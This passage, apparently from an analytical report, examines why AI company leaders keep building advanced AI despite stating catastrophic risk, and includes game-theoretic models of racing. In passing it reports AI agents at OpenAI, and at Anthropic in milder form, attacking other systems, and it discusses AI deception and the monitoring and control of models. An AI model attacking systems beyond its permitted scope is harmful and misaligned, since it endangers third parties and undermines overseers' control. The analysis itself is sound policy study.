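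These emails are fairly good evidence that the founders' fear was real, since they were writing to each other before OpenAI had anything to sell. But a rival company is much more prominent in the emails than in a statement about pandemics and nuclear war. The danger Altman and Musk had in mind was partly that Google would win, and Altman took four sentences to go from the question of stopping AI to a plan for building it.

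Not everyone at OpenAI was equally worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) relays a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation by Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, on how a coalition of laboratories might avert a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. This is one participant's recollection, and the released emails are a selection in which both sides of a lawsuit had an interest, so neither fully shows what the founders believed.

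### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). If the critics are right that the leaders don't believe what they say, the warnings are a sales technique, and there is no real acceptance of risk to explain.

Critics suspect several motives behind these warnings. One is hype, since an AI capable of threatening humanity would surely be capable of office work. Another is favourable regulation. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argues that Amodei wants rules that Anthropic can afford. Huang believes the companies want relief from laws that already apply to them. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that presenting a choice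 between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives grow very rich.

The timing of the 2026 warnings is the critics' best evidence. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could preserve its lead. Amodei's own proposal also lends some support to Huang's suspicion. In it, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government help. He is probably referring to competition law, in which case the companies would be asking for an exemption.

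Alexander replies that the leaders were worried long before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. Alexander adds that academics and people who have left the industry are just as concerned as those inside it.

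This is a strong reply to the claim that companies invented the danger. It works better for Amodei than for Altman, whose gloomiest remarks date from 2015, when he was recruiting for OpenAI. It is also weaker against critics who accept that the fear is sincere. Karpf's argument holds even if Amodei means every word, because he could still propose rules that suit his company. Lennard's also holds, because a sincere warning can still draw attention away from other problems. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats it as an open question whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk, and the answer doesn't depend on what any chief executive believes.

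Defenders can also point to commercial costs. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that cutting off access to Anthropic's models in China had cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant part of its revenue. He also said that withholding a model called Mythos from the public, because of its hacking abilities, had hurt the company commercially. Both claims are Amodei's own and reflect well on him. He also said in the interview that business customers "care a lot about trust". Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so a reputation for caution is valuable to it, and some of the lost revenue may have been an investment in that reputation.

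Huang also has an interest, because Nvidia sells AI chips and a slowdown would reduce demand for them. Since nearly everyone involved stands to gain from being believed, motives alone can't settle the argument. Leaders' behavior is more informative when sincerity and self-interest conflict. A sincere leader should support rules that hurt his own company more than its rivals, describe the danger to investors in the same terms as to the public, and keep issuing warnings after they start to hurt his business, which is when someone using doom as marketing should stop.

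By this standard, Altman's record looks worse than Amodei's. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but after American policy turned toward beating China, he called government approval disastrous and described the future in gentler terms. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but the change was convenient. Amodei has kept roughly the same estimate. His views on pace did change, but while Anthropic was in the lead, so he will face a harder test if the company falls behind.

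### Who openly accepts the risk

Amodei clearly meets a strict test of stated risk acceptance, under which a leader must name the danger, connect it with the company's own work and carry on by choice. He has repeatedly estimated the probability of catastrophe. In September 2026 he wrote that incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked other systems had also happened at Anthropic, in less severe form. In his November essay, he recalls that before founding the company he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", so he has evidently considered not doing this work and still chooses to do it.

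Altman also passes, mainly because of his earlier statements. In 2023 he wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were "existential", a single statement that covers the danger, the company and the decision to continue. Continuing was a choice even if, as he believed, nobody could stop AI, because he could have left others to build it. Musk passes because of his July 2025 remark, which he made just after his own company had released a more powerful model.

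Hassabis is a borderline case. He signed the extinction statement while heading a company that aims to build human-level AI, which he expects within a "handful of years". He has also called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". But he tends to speak of AI in general and has not said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Pichai falls short because he expects humanity to deal with the risk he describes. Zhang's signature shows concern about superintelligence, but Z.ai doesn't connect extreme risks with its own models in its corporate communications. Zuckerberg and Huang fall short because they don't accept the premise, and Liang has said too little to judge.

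The puzzle of openly accepted risk therefore clearly applies to three companies, and perhaps to a fourth. The leaders of Meta and the Chinese developers have said nothing comparable, yet their companies build the same kind of technology, so a willingness to gamble openly can't be what makes a company build advanced AI. Drift theory in its original form fits these companies more easily. A leader who thinks the danger is remote, and whose staff loosen one safeguard after another, would be in much the same position as the managers of the *Herald*.

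## The reasons they give for continuing, as conviction and as ideology

Amodei, Altman and Musk openly accept a chance of catastrophe, and each has explained why he keeps going. They and other AI leaders give many of the same reasons: others will build powerful AI anyway, a careful company at the front improves how its rivals behave, authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are too great to forgo, and the danger depends on how people build the technology. If the leaders would give up these beliefs when shown contrary evidence, they are acting from conviction. A critic who suspects ideology can grant that each reason sounds sensible and still wonder why all of them support what the companies were already doing.

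### Others will build it anyway

Altman used this argument before OpenAI existed, in the 2015 email that told Musk humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI. Musk came to it later, saying at the launch of xAI in July 2023 that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could but that a pause did not seem realistic. In June 2025 he told start-up founders that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Anthropic took a similar position that June; according to Fortune (2026), it would back a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms.

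The argument's two premises are that powerful AI will arrive whether or not this company builds it, and that refusing to do what others will do regardless prevents nothing. It follows only that staying out achieves little, not that joining is good, just as the certainty that somebody will burgle a house gives a passer-by no reason to help. To justify joining, the company also has to believe that its presence makes things better. Each of these companies is also one of the "others" that the rest point to, so they help make the first premise true.

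Some outsiders doubt that the offers to pause are sincere. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. The offers are little evidence of motive either way, because a leader who wanted to continue could safely announce a condition that nobody expects to see met, and one who sincerely believed the argument would set the same condition.

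### The race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei justifies continuing by arguing that if Anthropic builds carefully, it could lower the risk from the whole industry below what it would be if the company did not exist. He calls this a race to the top, and denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. In his account, rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and have to match its practices to attract the best staff, while its published risk analyses help the public oversee every company.

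Amodei's most concrete evidence comes from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei has a stake in the claim and is giving his impression of what happens inside other firms. Those firms may also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

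Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices swayed them, so rivals may be getting a false signal. His more serious objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that a company that competes for the lead pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate.

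Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that there is a real tension, because a leading company puts more pressure on the others to raise their standards but also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

### The marginal-risk calculation

Invented numbers make this tension easier to see. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 25 percent if a company stays out. If it joins, its good example lowers the risk by 4 points and the speed it adds raises the risk by 2. The total falls to 23 percent, so joining looks right. But if the example lowers the risk by only 2 points and the added speed raises it by 4, joining increases the total to 27 percent.

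| Total risk without the company | Effect of its example | Effect of the speed it adds | Total risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4 points | +2 points | 23% |
| 25% | −2 points | +4 points | 27% |
| 60% | −4 points | +2 points | 58% |
| 5% | −2 points | +4 points | 7% |

If R is the risk without the company, e is the reduction from its example, and s is the increase from its speed, then joining lowers the risk when R − e + s is less than R, or when e is greater than s. Because R cancels out, a chief executive who believes the total risk is 60 percent faces the same choice as one who believes it is 5 percent. The 25 percent figure, which has drawn most of the attention, therefore does not help determine whether Anthropic should exist.

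Adding and subtracting points is a simplification. The effects might be proportional, so that the example removes 16 percent of whatever risk there is and the speed adds 8 percent to it. R would then determine how large the effect of joining is, but still not whether joining helps or harms.

The total risk does matter, however, in deciding whether all the companies should stop. If a general halt would cut the risk from 25 percent to 5, the companies together are passing up a 20-point reduction, while one careful company lowers it by at most 2 points by taking part. A leader can defend taking part by citing the 2-point reduction and never discuss the 20-point one.

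Nobody has measured e or s. To estimate the value of a company's example, a researcher would have to know which safety practices its rivals would have adopted without it, and how much risk each practice removes. To estimate the harm from the company's speed, the researcher would have to know how much later the same capabilities would otherwise have arrived, and what the world would have done with the extra time.

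The two effects are also connected, since by Amodei's account both grow as a company moves ahead. Suppose a company content with second place cuts the risk by 3 points through its example and adds only half a point through speed. The total risk falls to 22.5 percent, lower than the 23 percent it would reach in the lead. Mowshowitz presses this point using Amodei's own footnote. The race to the top therefore supports being in the industry more than it supports leading it.

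### Authoritarian states and forgone cures

Amodei gave two more reasons in September 2026. He wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers. The first would happen if nobody built AI, and the second if only dictatorships did. But if Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would carry on, and humanity would still get most of the benefits, perhaps a little later. So a company cannot easily claim both that others will build AI regardless and that its own withdrawal would deprive the world of a cure for cancer. Both reasons are much stronger as arguments against a whole country or industry stopping.

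These reasons are serious arguments about the industry as a whole. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within about a decade. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new treatments and national security. If such forecasts are even roughly right, delay would also lead to deaths. But a delay of a year or two would lead to far fewer than a ban, so the benefits are a much stronger argument against stopping than against slowing down.

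The argument about authoritarian states depends on the premise that a country that starts late cannot catch up. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical article in The Cairo Review, describes a belief common among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do) wins outright. If that belief is false, coming second to China would be unwelcome but not fatal.

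Even if it is true, it doesn't justify building at top speed. In a policy paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping Chinese firms from training their models on the answers of American ones. In his September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the danger. The lead Anthropic hopes for would leave about enough time for this. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei now holds that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

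Altman also worries about concentrated power in democracies. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman thinks AI could go catastrophically wrong if people lost control of it, or if one person or company used it to impose a worldview on everybody else. Avoiding both, in his view, means following "a narrow middle path" on which no single country or laboratory gains outsized power. By that standard, an American company two years ahead of everyone would be a hazard. Altman and Brockman welcome commercial competition partly because it prevents such concentration, whereas Amodei warns that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. Despite this difference, each concludes that his own company should keep building.

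### Risk that depends on how people build

Amodei's argument against treating AI as a roll of dice has two premises. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the size of the risk depends on choices. Whether a criminal can use a model to design a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can inspect its workings, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong. The second, more ambitious premise is that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The first premise doesn't establish the second, because a risk that depends on choices could still be large even if developers make the best ones.

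Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but he doubts that careful work of the same kind will be enough for superintelligence. Nobody can yet show that he is wrong. The leaders also favour different methods. Musk said in 2023 that the safest AI would be one that is as curious and truth-seeking as possible, while Amodei's programme relies on safeguards, inspection and outside evaluators. No company can control the risk alone, because it also depends on what others do.

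### Who judges, who consents, and what would make them stop

Anthropic's claim that it lowers the total risk is its own judgement. Amodei admits to many mistakes but thinks the company's record, including times it gave up revenue or part of its lead, vindicates the strategy. His answer to the charge of self-assessment is to embed evaluators from outside organizations, such as the testing nonprofit METR. They would have nearly the same access as employees and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

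Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail without the force of law. He argues that evaluators will not be independent if Anthropic's funders pay them what its engineers earn, and that they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth as much. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Bank supervisors can do their work because governments require banks to admit them. Amodei largely agrees, since he wants legislation to require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators. But even an independent evaluator would be checking a company's conduct and could not tell whether e is greater than s.

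Another objection is that the people exposed to the danger never agreed to it. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*). This objection would apply even if the odds were good, just as an investor shouldn't stake her neighbour's savings on a good bet without asking.

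The companies reply that the public will be consulted. Amodei writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These offers concern how companies use AI and how far they take it, but the companies have already decided to build it.

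A defender could answer that nobody voted on the motor car either, and that patients waiting for a cure have not consented to a delay. The point about patients is good, but the comparison with cars is weaker because the early carmakers were not predicting a substantial chance of disaster for everyone. People usually consent to shared risks through their legislatures. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should be able to block the release of dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. This is Anthropic's best answer to the objection, although it would let the public's representatives stop a model's release but not the training that comes before it.

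Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and he also promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what observation would change the company's view, or who would decide that it had changed. In January, he wrote that much stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Such evidence may come too late for hazards in Rasmussen's most destructive class, where safety cannot depend on learning from a first accident.

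OpenAI's pledge has a similar gap. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin points out that they don't say what the first limit is, who would check it, or what the penalty for crossing it would be. They do propose a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, and they suggest tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to a trigger than anything in Amodei's sentence, because a test could show that monitoring had failed. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman adds that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument that people can control and monitor it. OpenAI would still decide whether its own case was credible. The company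 replies that it already paused training of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

### The ideology reading

Ideology is compatible with complete sincerity, so proof that the leaders mean what they say would not rule it out.

Belief in inevitability is the most obvious candidate. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where the money is and regulation can change that. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf's evidence is a close reading of one essay alongside the company's business plans. It supports an explanation based on self-interest at least as well as one based on ideology,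 and the two are hard to separate when a belief is also profitable. Quartz likewise read the January essay partly as a positioning statement by the head of a frontier laboratory.

Amodei's own forecast gives the charge some support. In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he gave a 90 percent chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will arrive within ten years. He attributed the remaining 10 percent to possible upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and to doubts about whether AI will master tasks whose results are hard to check. His explanation didn't mention that people might decide to stop, which is the one possibility that the argument from inevitability has to rule out.

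In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes something closer to a faith. She draws on several hundred interviews, many of them with current and former staff, and compares the AI companies to colonial empires that justified what they took by a civilizing mission. She recounts how Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy of an AI that had escaped its makers' intentions. The book is good evidence that people at OpenAI felt they had a historic task, though, as is usual in such reporting, people who have fallen out with a company are more willing to discuss it. The burning shows how strongly people held their beliefs, but not that evidence could not have changed them.

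Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace these beliefs further back. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) is named for the initials of seven overlapping movements. They include transhumanism, which hopes to redesign human beings with technology, effective altruism, which tries to do the most good per dollar, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres studied the movements' published writings and the people and money connecting them to the AI companies. They conclude that the race to build AGI grew out of these movements, whose roots they find in twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, people in the movements predict utopia if AGI goes well and extinction if it goes badly, so they see building it first and safely as a duty. Gebru and Torres would prefer narrow systems with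 a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

This would explain why fear of AI could lead people to build it. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued that earlier versions of the idea treated diverse and often hostile movements as a single plot and ignored their left-wing members. A more serious problem here is that the people who most want AI development to stop, including those behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, come from the same movements. If one set of beliefs leads some people to found AI companies and others to demand that governments close them, the beliefs alone can't explain why the founders continue. Knowing where an idea came from also doesn't tell us whether someone who holds it would abandon it.

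Amodei makes a similar accusation against the other side, warning in January against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, considers this an insult that lets Amodei avoid answering the arguments. Since each camp describes the other as a religion, it is better to look at what people did when the evidence changed.

### Amodei's change of mind

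Amodei's views on slowing down have changed a great deal. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, he saw little point in one, and he still defends that judgement. The models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he says studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic concentrated on measures such as transparency rules, export controls on chips and gathering data on AI's effects on jobs, which he says felt like all that was possible. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By June he wanted binding tests, because the model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous AI could be to computer security. In September he wrote that the industry must slow down, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from fully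 taking over its own improvement.

This is a good case for conviction, because someone whose beliefs did not depend on evidence would not have needed to change position. He had said beforehand that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence. He then saw that evidence in faster AI-driven progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents, and reversed a position he had published eight months earlier. He also connected the new facts to the old argument, explaining that a pause in 2023 would have provided time that nobody could use, while today's models give safety researchers plenty to study.

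The same history can support the ideology reading, because he changed his position only on speed. In November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", for the familiar reasons about authoritarian states, benefits and the possibility of building safely. People with a fixed central belief often adjust the beliefs around it. In January he had also rejected a slowdown as impossible, not as unnecessary, yet the two events that changed his mind were evidence of danger, which doesn't make a slowdown more feasible. If he dropped the claim of impossibility so easily, perhaps he had never based it on evidence.

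A fair answer to this is that danger changes what is politically possible. By Constantin's count, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies had called for action in July. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Altman and other leaders supported pacing. A slowdown that looked hopeless in January had many more supporters by September. But Amodei doesn't give this as one of his reasons.

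He probably holds his views on speed as convictions, since he changed them in response to evidence. It is still unknown whether he holds his belief in building AI the same way. He has kept that belief since he entered the field in 2014, but he has never said what would refute it, so nobody can tell whether it has been tested. Altman is harder to assess because his public position has moved both toward regulation and away from it, and he gives fewer reasons for the changes. Musk went from wanting a pause to preferring to take part because, he said, others would build AI anyway, not because it had become safer.

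### Whether either reading needs the migration model

The migration model isn't needed to explain why these men decided to build AI, because migration is supposed to happen without a decision and both readings involve one. The conviction reading is that they weighed the danger and judged that taking part would reduce it. The ideology reading is that they never seriously considered staying out.

Drift may still explain how a justification loosens after the decision. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that Anthropic's burden of proof seemed to have reversed. In 2023 the company wrote that it should always act as if AI might be extremely hard to make safe, unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before anyone took much stronger action. The *Challenger* engineers faced a similar demand when they could not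 quantify their worry about the cold. The reversal would be an instance of drift if nobody at Anthropic decided on it and it came about through a series of statements that each suited its occasion.

Stewart compares two statements that address somewhat different questions. The 2023 sentence was about how Anthropic itself should behave, while the 2026 passage was mainly about what governments should impose on everyone, including people who doubt the risk. A person can consistently demand more proof for a law than for a private precaution. Two quotations three years apart are also not enough to establish whether the change was gradual or deliberate.

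When Fortune asked Altman about the strain of running OpenAI, he said, "You get used to anything." He was talking about his own burden, not safety standards, but a drift theorist would ask whether standards of proof loosen in a similar way. One could check by comparing the companies' successive internal judgements of what counts as safe enough. If those judgements had become more lenient without anyone deciding that they should, a leader could keep sincerely promising to stop when safety became impossible, even though "safe" had come to mean something less strict.

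## Formal models of competition and simulations of drift

The argument that others will build powerful AI anyway depends on how companies respond to one another. One way to check it is with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. The players in these models usually know the risks exactly, so the models can show whether competition alone could lead a well-informed leader to risk a catastrophe. Safety researchers have also turned Rasmussen's migration model into computer simulations, in which managers know much less about the risks.

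### Two informed companies

In a simple example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or go fast. If both make the same choice, they split the prize, and if only one goes fast, that company takes the whole prize. If there is a catastrophe, the prize is destroyed and each company loses a further amount, L. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one goes fast and 25 percent if both do. Both companies know these payoffs and probabilities.

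A company's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus L times the chance of catastrophe.

| This company | Its rival | Expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 300 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 − 0.05L | 42.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 85 − 0.15L | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Careful | Fast | −0.15L | −15 | −45 | −60 |
| Fast | Fast | 37.5 − 0.25L | 12.5 | −37.5 | −62.5 |

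When L is 100, a company with a careful rival gets 70 by going fast and 42.5 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the company gets 12.5 by going fast and loses 15 by being careful. Going fast is better either way, so both companies do it and get 12.5 each, although they would get 42.5 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When L is 300, both companies still go fast, although each expects to lose 37.5 and would lose nothing if neither built AI.

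Whatever the rival does, going fast adds 37.5 to a company's expected prize and 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Going fast therefore benefits the company if and only if 0.10L is less than 37.5, which means L is below 375.

So how a leader weighs catastrophe against winning matters a great deal. A chief executive who thinks only about the company might put L fairly low, since a company can't lose more than everything it has. For someone who cares about eight billion lives, L should be far more than 3.75 times the prize, unless that person also thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster in itself. Competition alone explains racing only if leaders don't weigh catastrophe too heavily against the prize, so it is a weak explanation for the leaders who sound most worried, assuming they mean it.

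The game also leaves out any benefit from getting AI sooner. The discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a case where both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. That case requires a very low chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't fit a leader who puts the chance at 10 to 25 percent.

### When holding back does not reduce the risk

More generally, racing is worthwhile for a company when the expected gain from it, g, exceeds d × L, where d is how much the company's own racing raises the risk. In the game above, g is 37.5 and d is 0.10. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the case where d is zero.

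Tan's two players, which represent countries such as the United States and China, compete to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π, the AGI does what its makers intend and is worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. More time for safety research raises π, with diminishing returns. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the first to deploy, πV − (1 − π)D − I
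- for the other player, −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that π is 75 percent, I is 30 and D is 300. Going first beats going second if the AGI is worth more than 40, but going first has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 140. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region" because a player there deploys despite expecting a loss. If D rises to 3,000, the lower limit stays at 40 and the upper one rises to 1,040. In this model, a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region without deterring anyone.

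Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection, because the rival will deploy anyway and its mistake would ruin everyone.

The conclusion depends on that last assumption. In Tan's model, AGI is safer when there is more time for research, so if one player's restraint led the other to wait too, D would no longer cancel out. A study published by RAND, which Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the players in that study choose before the race begins, whereas players already in a race have to expect their rivals to speed up.

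Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster won't stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. Rival leaders agreed in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, which is some evidence against this prediction, though it only shows what they say.

### Racing to make the outcome safer

A company may also believe that its own participation lowers the risk, which makes d negative. In the two-company example, if one company is already going fast, the other may think the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if it stays careful but only 10 percent if it joins the race, because its methods are superior. Staying careful is then worth −0.15L to it, and joining is worth 0.90 × 50 − 0.10L, or 45 − 0.10L. Joining is better by 45 + 0.05L, which is positive at any L. This advantage grows with L, so a leader who dreads catastrophe more has a stronger reason to race.

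If both companies reason this way, both can badly underestimate their losses. Suppose L is 1,000. Each joins the race because it expects to lose 55 by racing and 150 by staying careful. But the true risk with two fast companies is 25 percent, so each company's expected loss is actually 212.5. If both had stayed careful, it would have been only 2.5.

The belief justifies racing only against a rival that is already racing. If L is above 375 and the rival is careful, being careful is still better. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both companies are careful and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Anthropic's offer to pause if other leading developers do the same makes sense in this situation.

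Tan calls it "benevolent preemption" when a player tries to be first because it believes its rivals would be less safe. In Tan's equations, this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first, equal to D times the difference between the player's chance of success and its rival's. Suppose a player in the earlier example thinks its chance is 80 percent and its rival's is 75 percent. The premium is 15 when D is 300 and 150 when D is 3,000. In the second case, the player would give up the 30 to deploy first even if the AGI had no economic value.

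*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes another reason some people give for thinking that racing makes AI safer. They argue that researchers need more capable systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over.

A well-meaning company can get this judgement wrong, and a mistake is more likely when there are several such companies. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on a personal judgement of whether the step would serve the common good. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it, but one overestimate is enough for the step to be taken. Such steps therefore happen more often than they should, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

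Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each person's estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking the step for a good one. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50 percent for four people and 82 percent for ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

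One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who saw in 1939 that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. At first he told no one. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on such a bomb, and Britain's bomb project followed. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

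For AI, the step might be founding another frontier company for the sake of safety. People who thought this would make the race worse presumably stayed out, so the founders would tend to be those with the most favourable estimates. If so, their sincere confidence is weak evidence that they are right. The analogy is imperfect because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, while the case for benevolent preemption assumes that it matters who wins.

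"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that each person consider how good the step would look if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of its model, four people do best if each acts only when they estimate the step's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. The curse works in reverse when a plan needs everybody and one objector can spoil it. This would apply to a pause that a single developer could ruin by refusing.

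### Why knowing who is ahead can raise the risk

An older model concerns how far teams would reduce safety to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suppose that n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the teams' enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

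They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. First suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won without the cut, the cut lowers its payoff by ε. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

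The same method gives formulas for two other situations. With μ at 2, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take risks to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team cuts safety when the second is close behind.

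This finding is about knowing who is ahead. In all three situations, every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so the model gives no reason to think that stating a p(doom) makes a race worse. Publishing scores that show how close two developers are might make it worse. In the model, a disaster is also no worse than a rival's success at full enmity. This is like setting L fairly low in the two-company game, which makes racing easier to explain.

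Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through a "persistent ratchet effect", in which each team cuts safety slightly in response to the others. An outsider would see many small steps toward danger, as in the migration model, even though every team took its steps knowingly.

### Races between states

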